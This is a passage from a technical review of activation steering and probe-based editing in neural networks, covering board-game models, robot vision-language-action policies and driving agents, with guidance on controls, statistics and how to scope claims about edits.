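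To change a tile, Li and colleagues took gradient steps on the activation until the probe classified the tile as the new colour, then repeated this in later layers to keep those layers from restoring the old colour. Tucker and colleagues had applied essentially the same procedure to their classifier and agents earlier that year. Othello allows an exact check that is unavailable for a driving agent, because one can list the legal moves on the altered board and compare them with the network's predictions. After the edits, the predictions closely matched the legal moves, even for boards that no real game could produce.

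Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that probes needed a hidden layer only because of how the discs were labelled. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it is "mine" when Black is to move, or "theirs" when White is to move. No weighted sum can express this either-or pattern, so linear probes trained on black and white failed. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "theirs" were accurate, and adding a direction to the activation was enough to flip a disc. A researcher who tried only black and white labels might have concluded that linear edits don't work on this network.

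Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer on the text of chess games. Linear probes could recover the positions of the pieces, and edits to the activations could remove a piece from the network's internal board. The network had also learned to estimate how good the players were, since strong and weak players make different moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

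Board edits such as removing a piece change the position from which the network computes its move. Raising the skill estimate instead changes which kind of player the network imitates, and leaves the position as it was. This edit can only bring out play that the network has already learned from recorded games. A network trained on one player's moves, or by reward alone, may have no such estimate to raise.

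## Editing robot policies

Most recent edits to robot policies involve vision-language-action models. These start as vision-language models trained on images and text from the web, and researchers train them further to output movements. OpenVLA encodes each movement as a few special tokens and outputs them one at a time. π0.5, the policy in most of the experiments below, has a language backbone that processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them, typically in ten steps, into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries these out, and the model plans again from new camera images.

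These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so edits to them are better evidence about acting over many steps than about reinforcement learning.

### Speed, height and grip

An early attempt to edit these models used no probe. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose contribution to the activation corresponds to words such as "fast" or "slow". They held a handful of these neurons at a high value while the model ran. In simulation, OpenVLA moved the gripper on average 27.73% further with the "fast" neurons held high than with the "slow" ones.

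On a real robot arm, with a different model, editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and editing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons had hardly any effect, and neither did editing randomly chosen neurons. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal path as high and fast. The speed result is limited because the edited models' movements were computed at each step but the robot carried out only the unedited model's movements. It shows that the edit changes the next movement, but not what happens when the edited movements determine what the robot sees next.

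*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes and edited activations by the smallest shift that brings the probe's score into a target range. The researchers first probed the language part of four models for the arm's current position and the movement the model was about to command. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but much less of the variation in the commands. Some of these models receive the arm's position as an input, so a probe on their activations may just be recovering that input.

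The edited π0.5 then ran whole episodes. In one simulated experiment, the arm had to lift an object by less than 10 centimetres or by more than 20 while completing its usual task. The edits made the robot keep to these limits much more often, and it still usually completed the task. Changing the instruction had little effect. A much simpler method that leaves the activations unchanged, clipping any commanded movement that would break the limit, also worked well, because the gripper's height follows almost directly from the commands.

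No such shortcut exists for how a robot grasps an object or which object it picks. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot made the preferred choice. The first row comes from 100 simulated episodes, and each of the others from 50 episodes on a real robot.

| Preferred choice | Unedited | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
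| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The mug result is impressive because Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the probes on the 50 episodes of the unedited policy, in which the robot took the handle only seven times. They don't report edits in random directions, and this omission matters most for the last two rows. The unedited robot chose between the two objects about evenly, so a strong push in any direction might have decided which one it took. If such a push were equally likely to favour either object, it would favour the intended one in both tasks a quarter of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the mug result, because the unedited robot strongly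 preferred the rim.

The edits in these experiments slowed the model by only about 1%, but their success depends on where they are made. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes edits to a language backbone that were meant to open or close the gripper. By layer 28, these edits worked no more often than a control edit, although a probe could still predict how wide the gripper would open.

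### Instructions that a policy encodes but doesn't follow

The gap between the information that can be decoded from a robot policy and the information the policy uses is clearest when its instructions change. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies in scenes where they had learned to pick up one object, but asked for a different object that was also visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two policies tested went for the old object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

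Linear probes on the activations for the instruction's words identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This is unsurprising because the object's name is part of the input at those positions, and a probe on the raw words would probably do as well. The result does rule out one explanation of the failure, that the network loses the name during processing.

The policies still use language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on one set of tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of tasks with different goals. Training on demonstrations seems to have reorganised the activations more around the scene than around the named object, though Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this causes the failure.

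Their experiments change the instructions but not the activations, so they don't show whether an edit could make the policy act on the new name. In other work, probe-based edits determined whether π0.5 chose the banana or the fork, but Jeong and colleagues could change only the path and speed of their robot arm, which still headed for the same mug. Without edits, π0.5 had no clear preference between the two objects, whereas the robot arm's policy had a firm preference for that mug. This fits Jeong and colleagues' theory that an edit can only shift probability among movements the policy might make anyway.

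### Pushing a policy towards success

Lei and colleagues edited π0.5 in *RoboIRS* without naming any feature in advance. They trained probes to tell successful episodes from failed ones and used the probes' weights to make the frozen policy succeed more often. They tested the edited policy on 15 simulated tasks with backgrounds or object positions absent from its training demonstrations. They chose tasks that the unedited policy completed in roughly 10% to 85% of episodes, so that they could collect both successes and failures.

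Each task had recordings of up to ten successful and ten failed episodes. Every step of a successful episode was labelled 0. In a failed episode, the label changed from 0 to 1 at the first step where the gripper left the space covered in the successful episodes. This keeps the good steps before a mistake out of the failure group, but it defines failure by the gripper's position, so the probe may partly learn where the arm is.

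The action expert has 18 layers, and in each layer it keeps a separate activation of 1,024 numbers for each of the ten movements it is planning. Lei and colleagues trained one linear probe for every combination of layer and movement, or 180 per task, and tested them on episodes they had kept out of training. The probes' average AUROC was 0.88. In each layer, the team then edited only the activation whose probe had the highest AUROC, and only in the last refinement step:

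*z*′ = *z* + *sα* (‖*z*‖ / ‖*w*‖) *w*

Here *w* is the probe's weight vector, *s* is either +1 or −1, and *α* is the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length. Five strengths from 0.03 to 0.20 were tried on 20 episodes each, and the best one was tested on 150 episodes per task.

The average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Success rates rose on 12 of the 15 tasks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two. The table compares this result with other ways of editing the same policy.

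| Edit | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 |
| One random direction | 44.0 |
| Probe weights, least accurate position in each layer | 52.7 |
| Probe weights, all positions in the most accurate layer | 54.3 |
| Difference between group means, random position in each layer | 56.5 |
| Probe weights, random position in each layer | 57.3 |
| Probe weights, most accurate position, all refinement steps | 59.3 |
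| Difference between group means, most accurate position | 62.6 |
| Probe weights, most accurate position, last refinement step | 66.2 |

Editing along a random direction did not help, but the experiment tested only one such direction, and in Sokoban the success of random edits varied greatly between sets of weights.

The probes seem to have helped more by showing where to edit than by supplying the direction. Moving from a random position to the one where the probe was most accurate added about nine points for probe weights and six for mean differences. Using probe weights instead of mean differences added less than four points at the best position and less than one at a random position. The gain at the best position depends on a single task, putting a milk carton in a basket, where probe weights reached 72.7% and the mean difference 16.0%. Without that task, the averages are 65.7% for probe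 weights and 65.9% for mean differences. The robot results therefore don't settle which of the two makes the better edit.

On a real robot, the edits raised the number of successful episodes out of 50 from 12 to 22 for removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 for pulling out a USB connector. The combined success rate rose from 18% to 38%, a gain of about three standard errors.

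### When moving towards failure helps

Subtracting the probe's weights worked best in seven of the twelve tasks that improved. This was the expected direction, because Lei and colleagues labelled failure as 1, so the weights point towards failure. In the other five tasks, and in both real-robot tasks, success rose when the team added the weights, although this makes the probe more confident that the robot is failing.

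| Task improved by moving towards "failure" | Unedited (%) | Edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet, new background | 17.3 | 68.0 |
| Put the milk in the basket, new background | 19.3 | 72.7 |
| Put the alphabet soup in the basket, objects swapped | 39.3 | 90.0 |
| Put the butter in the basket, objects swapped | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Move the bowl from the top drawer to the plate, new background | 25.3 | 34.0 |
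| Remove a memory module, real robot | 24.0 | 44.0 |
| Pull out a USB connector, real robot | 12.0 | 32.0 |

The five simulated tasks gained 35 points on average, compared with 23 for the seven tasks that improved in the expected direction.

Lei and colleagues suggest that the weights represent some factor that each task needs in the right amount, so some tasks need more of it and others less. They chose the edit's sign by trial, testing one first and trying the other only if success fell steadily as the edit got stronger.

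The policy may also compensate for what the edit makes it represent, as Jeong and colleagues suggested for their static probe. If the probe's weights partly encode "the gripper has strayed", adding them could make the policy correct its course, which might prevent the failure. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks.

A third possibility is that the edits have the opposite of their intended effect. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports this for the same policy, on the simulated tasks that Lei and colleagues' variants are based on. Every direction that predicted movement along the positive x-axis pointed against the gradient of that movement, so an edit along it sent the arm the opposite way. A probe trained with labels showed the same reversal. A uniform reversal can't explain the results in *RoboIRS*, however, because every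 task would then improve when the edit moves towards failure.

The probe identified a useful line through the activations, but it took a trial to determine which way to move along it. Tucker and colleagues did not need a trial because they knew what the probe should output.

The probe was less accurate than average on the three tasks that did not improve, with AUROCs of 0.701, 0.820 and 0.827 at the edited positions, compared with an average of 0.90. In one of these tasks, some failed episodes had activations like those of successful episodes after the edit, but the success rate did not change.

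### Transfer to other tasks and another policy

Each of these directions is specific to one task, and Lei and colleagues report only two attempts to reuse one. The task of putting a bowl on a plate has one version with a new background and another with the objects' positions swapped. The direction from the new-background version raised success in the swapped-position version from 62% to 86%, although the swapped-position version's own direction had not helped. In both versions, most failures came from the robot gripping the bowl inaccurately.

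In the other attempt, a direction from one version of the alphabet soup task lowered success in another version to 46%, from 59.3% for the unedited policy. The robot tended to confuse the soup with butter in the first version and with salad dressing in the second. Two attempts are too few to show when transfer works, but they suggest that a direction corrects a particular mistake and works where the same mistake recurs.

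Lei and colleagues also applied the procedure to Cosmos Policy, which generates video and movements with the same network and has no separate action expert. The model represents its movements at 196 positions, so editing one position would change very little. They trained a probe on the average of the representations at all 196 positions and edited every position in the last layer. Across eight tasks, the average success rate rose from 35.4% to 55.4%. The largest gain on a single task was from 36.7% to 92.2%, while one task got slightly worse.

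Lei and colleagues trained these probes on rescaled activations and tried both ways of converting the weights back. Dividing each weight by the spread of its neuron's activations worked better on five tasks, and multiplying by it worked better on the other three. The procedure therefore carried over to a different kind of network, but the position, layer and scaling all had to change, and the best scaling differed between tasks. They report no random-direction control for this policy.

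### Gates built from successes and failures

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, also start from successful and failed episodes but train no probe. They multiply the activation by a matrix that weakens some directions more than others. The matrix, called a conceptor, depends on how much the activations vary along each direction. If the variance along a direction is *λ*, the conceptor multiplies that part of the activation by

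*λ* / (*λ* + *c*)

where *c* is a constant that the researcher chooses. With *c* = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its value, and one with a variance of 0.25 keeps 20%.

Miao and colleagues compute one conceptor from successful episodes and another from failed ones, and combine them so that a direction scores highly only if it varies a lot in successes and little in failures. Suppose a direction has the factor *a* in the first conceptor and *b* in the second. The combined factor is

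1 / (1/*a* + 1/(1 − *b*) − 1)

For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 this gives 0.73, and for *a* = *b* = 0.9 it gives 0.10. The edit mixes the result with the original activation, so at a strength of 0.1 the first direction keeps 97% of its value and the second keeps 91%. Like projection, the gate can only weaken parts of the activation, so it can't add information that the policy failed to represent.

Miao and colleagues' gate raised π0.5's success rate on ten long simulated tasks from 43% to 80%, while adding the difference between the group means gave 47%. Lei and colleagues gained much more from adding mean differences, perhaps because they used probes to choose where to add them. On a set of kitchen tasks, the gate raised the success rate of NVIDIA's robot policy GR00T N1.5 from 59% to 75%. A gate with the same factors but random directions gave 58%, which indicates that the directions matter.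 On a real robot, Miao and colleagues report an average gain of 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials per task.

Two features of these experiments may make the gains look larger than they would be elsewhere. Miao and colleagues edited partly trained versions of the policies on two of the three simulated benchmarks, because the finished versions hardly ever failed. In the comparison with random gates, they also report the best result over a range of settings, each tested on 15 episodes. If the edits had no effect on a policy that succeeds half the time, the best of nine settings would still show a success rate of about 69% on average. The random gates went through the same kind of selection and did not improve on the unedited policy, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, unless the researchers tried far fewer settings for the random gates.

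The figures on reusing a gate for a different task are hard to interpret. One reused gate supposedly added 67 points on a task that the unedited policy already completed in 80% of episodes, according to the main results.

An outside test found much less benefit. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 with the version of the gate that uses only successful episodes. The success rate went from 69.0% to 68.4% on one set of nine simulated tasks, from 62.3% to 65.3% on another, and from 31.1% to 21.1% on a real robot. Miao and colleagues had found this version weaker than the full one on their long tasks, and Zhou and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method. Even so, the gate's benefit seems to depend on the policy, the tasks and the tuning.

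### Choosing when to edit

Zhou and colleagues' own method edits only when an episode seems to be going wrong. For each task, they pick the sparse autoencoder direction whose activation over time differs most between successful and failed episodes, using 24 episodes in all. During a new episode, the method compares the direction's activation so far with its activation in those earlier episodes. It edits only if there is enough evidence and the pattern is closer to the failures, and it sets the size and sign of each edit separately.

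The method raised success from 69.0% to 77.7% and from 62.3% to 71.9% on the two simulated sets of tasks, and from 31.1% to 52.2% on the real robot. On a third simulated benchmark, it raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%. With both checks removed, so that the edits ran all the time, success on that benchmark was 22.4%, slightly below the unedited policy's rate. Adjusting the size and sign of the edits mattered less. On the first set of tasks, a fixed positive edit with the checks in place still reached 75.8%.

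In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a robot follows written instructions through a building and a person decides when to edit, as in the human assistance that Tucker and colleagues had in mind. When the operator sees the robot take a wrong turn or go in circles, they apply an edit that makes the model write out its reasoning before it continues. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4% in just over 40 real-world trials. In a separate test, the edit direction made the model reason in up to 100% of cases, compared with at most 3% for random directions.

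The edited policy had a second chance that the unedited policy never had, which may explain some of its higher success rate. A fair control would interrupt the robot at the same moment and let it continue without the edit, since it might have recovered from some of the failures anyway. The operator only judges that something has gone wrong, and the model still has to work out where it should have turned. In Tucker and colleagues' proposal, a person would give the model that information.

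## Testing an edit and setting the scope of the claim

Most of the agent experiments, including the navigation robot's trials, lack at least one control. Running the tests in a fixed order helps, because an early failure changes what the later results mean.

### The probe's reading changes but the behaviour doesn't

An edit's effect on its own probe is no evidence that it worked, so Canby and colleagues calculate completeness from their second set of probes:

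completeness = 1 − *d*(probabilities after the edit, target probabilities)

The probabilities come from the second probe, and *d* is the total variation distance. For a yes-or-no property, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If an edit is meant to write in "car near" and the second probe then gives that a probability of 90%, the completeness is 0.9. When a researcher deletes a property, the target is 50%, and the distance is doubled so that the worst result still scores zero. A deletion that leaves the second probe at 90% has a completeness of 0.2.

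When an edit doesn't change the behaviour, low completeness suggests that it has probably changed little beyond its own probe's output. If completeness is high, the later layers may not use the information the probes read, or the network may have no suitable response to the fact.

Before restricting their edit to a few directions, Liu and Chen checked that their world model could respond to a changed velocity. They gave it the new velocity through its normal input and confirmed that it predicted the right future. They then took the whole difference between the memory states with and without the change and added it to the unedited memory, which had to produce the same prediction. A researcher could run similar checks on a driving agent by showing the policy a scene with a nearby car, then copying that scene's activation into the blinded car's network. In a feed-forward policy, the copy must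 produce the same action as the real scene, so a mismatch means the code has a mistake. If the car brakes in both cases but not after the probe's edit, the direction or size of that edit is wrong.

### A random push does as well

In Sokoban, the results of random edits varied greatly from one set of weights to another, and a single random direction can't show that spread. Lei and colleagues' robot tests used one random direction, and the Sokoban tests used five. A probe direction no better than random would beat one random direction half the time, all of five one time in six, and all of nineteen one time in twenty.

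Random directions are also a weak control because they barely overlap with anything the later layers use. They may do nothing even when many meaningful directions would have the desired effect. Liu and Chen therefore added two kinds of wrong-target control, editing the wrong disc or editing at the wrong time. They also included a no-op control, which leaves the memory unchanged.

The no-op control was essential when Liu and Chen edited a disc's position instead of its velocity. They shifted the disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units, and at every size the edited memory led to a future that met the accuracy criterion in all three networks. Without controls, they would have reported a perfect score. But the unedited memory and a randomly pushed one also led to futures that met the criterion, presumably because the shifts were small compared with the error it allowed.

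The main doubt about the road junction is that any push towards "stop" might have prevented collisions. A wrong-target control would settle this. The researcher could write "no car near" into a sighted car's activations as another car approaches, and "car near" when the road is empty. If the edit carries the information, the sighted car should drive on in the first case and stop in the second. If the edit is only a general push towards stopping, the car would stop in both.

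### Other behaviour changes too

Selectivity compares the second probes' probabilities for a property that the edit should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − *d*(probabilities after, probabilities before) / *m*

Here *m* is the largest possible change from the starting point. Suppose a probe assigns 80% probability to "the other noun is plural" before the edit and 60% after. The distance is 0.2 and the largest possible change is 0.8, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

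Canby and colleagues trained the second probes on sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. Otherwise the probe for one noun could partly detect the number of the other. Kumar and colleagues proved that this weakness can arise even when a property is easy to learn. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
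|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient steps through a multi-layer probe (three variants) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Deletion with linear methods (two variants) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

The gradient edits are the closest to the 2022 method. In this layer they largely rewrote the subject's number, but they also greatly disturbed the other noun. The linear rewriting and one of the deletions used the same trained probes, so the gap between their results comes from the rule for moving the activation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that when such flexible edits change a model's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the edited property or the side effects caused the change.

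Second probes can only detect side effects on properties that someone has labelled. With agents, a researcher can also count how often episodes fail in each way. *Understanding RL Vision* reports a test of a hand edit that blinds an agent to buzzsaws in CoinRun, a platform game. The original and edited agents each played 10,000 levels. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while every other kind of failure stayed at or below 0.16%.

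Another edit was meant to blind the agent to enemies moving left. It raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%, but deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. The researchers report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but an eightfold rise over 10,000 levels is far too large to be chance. Enemies can change direction, which may explain part of the rise. In a test of 100 levels, this side effect would have caused about one extra death, too few to notice.

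### The edit works at one strength only

An edit that carries information should have more effect as it gets stronger, at least until it pushes the activation outside the range the network normally produces. If it works at one strength but fails at slightly lower and higher ones, luck is more likely the explanation. Canby and colleagues found that beyond a certain strength, selectivity falls and reliability stops improving. The gradient edits could damage BERT's verb choices as much as the linear rewriting did, but only at strengths above their most reliable setting, so the strength with the largest effect on behaviour is not necessarily the best one.

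Size also affects comparisons between directions. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took image generators that other teams had tuned further by reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce each one's improvement by adding fixed vectors to the original model's activations. Adding the average difference between the two models' activations achieved 61% of the gain from tuning on a human-preference score, while vectors optimised for the purpose achieved 91%. When the average-difference vectors were stretched to the length of the optimised ones, they achieved 79%, so length alone accounted for more than half of the gap between the two methods.

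For a second skill, writing legible text in images, the average difference achieved only 22% of the gain, while the optimised vectors achieved 94%. The average difference fell short here because of its direction, as the part of the optimised vectors at right angles to it kept 96% of their effect. Comparing the vectors at a single strength would not have distinguished this case from the first.

### Choosing the strength and counting episodes

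If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the rate measured over *n* independent episodes has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table shows the standard error for a success rate of 50%, where it is largest.

| Episodes per condition | Standard error of one success rate | Standard error of the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 10 points |
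| 150 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

A gain of ten points is thus well within chance at 20 episodes and less than two standard errors at 150.

Starting the edited and unedited agents from the same states makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, over 150 shared starting states, the edit turns 30 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures. The success rate rises by ten percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4 points instead of the 5.7 points for separate starting states. Calculating the smaller error requires recording both agents' results for every starting state, as well as the two totals.

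Choosing an edit's strength on the same episodes used for the final score inflates that score. With five strengths and 20 episodes each, as in Lei and colleagues' robot tests, a policy that succeeds half the time would score about 63% on average at its best strength even if the edit did nothing. Their separate test on 150 episodes removes this bias as long as it reused none of the episodes used to choose the strength. But with only 20 episodes per strength, one that is truly ten percentage points worse than another will look better about a quarter of the time, so the final score may understate what the edit can do.

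Testing an edit therefore needs three separate sets of episodes: one to train the probe, one to choose the layer, sign and strength, and one for the final score. Random directions need the same search over strengths as the probe's direction, or the comparison favours the probe.

Liu and Chen also used separate networks for tuning and testing. They chose the number of directions on three trained networks, fixed every setting, and then trained three new networks for the final test. They tested each new network on two sets of cases, one with collisions between the discs and one without. At least 87% of cases met the criteria in five of these six tests, but only 71% did in the other, and that network failed.

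Running more episodes per network is no substitute for training more networks. If the edit's benefit varies between trained networks with a standard deviation of ten points, the average over five networks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many episodes each network plays.

### Giving the information at the input or the output works better

Some edits outperform every random direction but still do worse than a much simpler method. Simpler methods can change the output, by ruling out classes in a classifier or clipping a robot's commands, or the input, by correcting the observation or rewording the instruction.

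Changing the input can also show how much of the possible effect an edit achieves. When the CoinRun researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died from them in 32.2% of levels. The edited agent died from visible buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels. The edit therefore produced about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, presumably because the network also detected them through features that the edit did not change.

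For language models, the obvious alternative to an edit is to write the request in the prompt. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with several ways of editing activations on three models. Prompting beat every edit at making the models follow instructions such as "answer in lowercase". It also did better when an agent had to choose whether to use a tool, ask a question or decline, and then see the conversation through. On one model, scoring only the initial decision would have ranked an edit slightly above prompting (42.0% correct against 40.5%), but the edit led to a successful follow-up less often (16.25% against 24.5%).

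In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a new editing method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Prompting was still best on AxBench, which tests how well a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers.

If a simpler method outperforms the edit, the researcher can say that the edit is better than doing nothing, but can recommend it only where the simpler method isn't possible.

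### What changed between the classifier and the agents

An edit that passes all these tests works in one network on one task. Tucker and colleagues make a broader claim because their experiments cover both classifiers and agents. But these experiments differ in many ways besides whether the network is a classifier or an agent.

| | Image classifier | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Photographs | The car's location and the occupancy of eight cells |
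| Network | Six-layer convolutional | Small feed-forward |
| Training signal | Correct labels | Reward |
| Fault to repair | The network's own mistakes | A hidden car, in a network that was almost always right |
| Probe | One to three layers | Two or three layers |
| Edit | Up to 600 steps, once per image | 50 steps at every moment of the episode |
| Measure | Correct labels among 1,000 images | Episodes without a collision, out of 100 |

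The driving agent gained far more from the edits than the classifier did, but this doesn't show that the method suits agents better. The agent's fault was easier to repair, and the larger gain could also come from the repeated edits, the simpler input or the less strict measure.

Even if each of the seven differences added a fixed amount to the gain, a researcher would need at least eight different experiments to work out those amounts and the starting value. The paper has only three, and the grid world changes the network again, to a recurrent one, so the paper's results can't show whether training on reward helps, hurts or makes no difference.

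The variety of the training data may matter too. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a technique for finding a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the technique produced recognisable patterns, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun agent it produced only clouds of colour. The researchers suspected that the game's images were too uniform.

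They also trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two of the researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. On average, 20% did for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, but they suggest that a difference between a classifier and an agent may come from how varied their training data is, regardless of whether they were trained on labels or rewards.

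### A matched experiment

A researcher could isolate the effect of the training signal by training three copies of a network on the same images, starting from the same initial weights. The first copy would learn from reward by driving at a simulated road junction, which it sees as images. The researcher would record those images and train the second copy to imitate the finished agent's actions on them. The third copy would learn to classify the same images using labels such as clear road, car ahead or car crossing. The researcher would repeat the procedure with several sets of initial weights.

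The researcher would test the same property, "a car is near", in all three networks, with the same form of probe, training images and layer. The edits would have the same size relative to the length of the activation, because different training may produce activations of different lengths. The networks have different outputs, so the raw effects aren't comparable. The researcher could instead report each edit's effect as a share of the change in output caused by inserting a car into the picture.

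Finally, the researcher would let the imitating copy and the reward-trained copy drive. Comparing their results in the same episodes would show the effect of the training signal. To find out what feedback from the environment adds, the researcher would compare the imitating copy's results on single images with its results in episodes.

The comparison between labels and imitation is the easiest to keep fair. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022) points out that behaviour cloning uses the same networks, optimisers and kinds of loss as image classification. Any difference between them must therefore come from the data. In the paper's examples, images that call for the same action can be harder to recognise as a group than images of the same kind of object.

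The nearest existing study compares representations but doesn't edit them. Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, started from a virtual rodent that had learned four tasks by reinforcement learning, such as jumping over gaps and finding objects in a maze. They then trained networks with the same design as the image-processing part of the rodent's network in seven other ways, using images from the rodent's exploration. Some learned from labels, such as which task the rodent was doing, and others learned without them, for example by reconstructing the image.

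The reward-trained network's representations differed most from the others. Its last layer needed 22 directions to account for 85% of the variation between images, compared with one to seven for the label-trained networks. Linear classifiers could still decode the task from that layer well, and the rodent's orientation and reward fairly well. Probes can therefore decode the same property from networks that organise their activations very differently, so similar probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that edits will work equally well. The comparison is limited because there was only one reward-trained network, against three of each other kind, and it was trained as part of a larger agent with a memory and input about its own body.

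Lindsay and colleagues also tried imitation. A network that saw only the images predicted the rodent's movements very poorly. When they added information about the rodent's body, the predictions improved, but the network learned to ignore the images completely. The images apparently mattered for longer-term goals and had little to do with the next movement. A matched experiment therefore needs a task in which one image is enough to choose the action, such as driving at a junction when the image shows the other cars.

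Many current systems learn from data first and from reward afterwards, so a fourth copy could be trained the same way. Meral and colleagues optimised vectors that were identical for every prompt, yet these achieved 90% to 96% of the gains from reinforcement learning in six image generators. Reward seems mostly to have strengthened abilities those models already had. If the same holds for agents, probes trained before the reward stage might remain useful after it. The finding doesn't apply to agents that learn from reward alone, as Tucker and colleagues' did.

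### Carrying a result to another network

A claim about agents in general also has to hold for networks that nobody has tested. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and lists ways two instances can share a mechanism. The mechanism may perform the same function in both, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, have the same connections to other parts of the network, or correspond to the same region of the networks' weights or activations. A finding can carry over in one of these ways but not the others.

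Trott tested two of them on language models of four sizes, each trained from nine different sets of initial weights. He looked for attention heads that focus on the token (word or word fragment) just before the current one. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens, but their depth in the network varied much more.

The same distinction applies to edits. Saying that agents of a certain kind encode nearby cars is a claim about function, while advice to edit the second layer is about position. Reusing a stored vector requires the activations themselves to match. The Sokoban results support claims about function much better than claims about position, because other networks also stored plans but the best layer to edit changed.

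*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in language models can be partly reused between related models. Vectors moved into a base model from a further-trained version of it gave 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base model's own vectors gave. Such models share most of their training history. There is no reason to expect two agents trained from different initial weights to use the same neurons for the same fact, so a researcher will probably need to train a new probe for each.

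For agents, Trott's definition also has to include the environment and the reward, because an agent's policy produces its training data.

### A template for the claim

Liu and Chen state in advance where their claim applies, as a combination of the states, the edits and the time steps they tested. With the model, the training and the controls added, a claim about an edit could take this form:

> [Model] was trained with [signal] in [environment or data]. Editing its representation at [layer] along a [type of probe] direction for [property], with [strength, and how it was chosen], changed [behaviour] from [x] to [y] over [n] episodes in [states]. [No-op, random, wrong-target and input controls] gave [results].

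For the driving agent, the template turns Tucker and colleagues' conclusion that their approach is widely applicable into a narrower statement:

In five sets of small feed-forward policies trained with REINFORCE at a simulated road junction, editing raised the share of episodes without a collision from 86% to a median above 99%. At every moment, the edit took 50 gradient steps at the second layer, through a three-layer probe for "another car is next to the junction". The test used 100 episodes with two cars, one of which could not see the other. The paper reports the unedited result but no random-direction, wrong-target or corrected-input control, and doesn't explain how the team chose the number of gradient steps.

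The classifier and grid-world experiments need separate sentences because they use different models, properties, edit strengths and measures.
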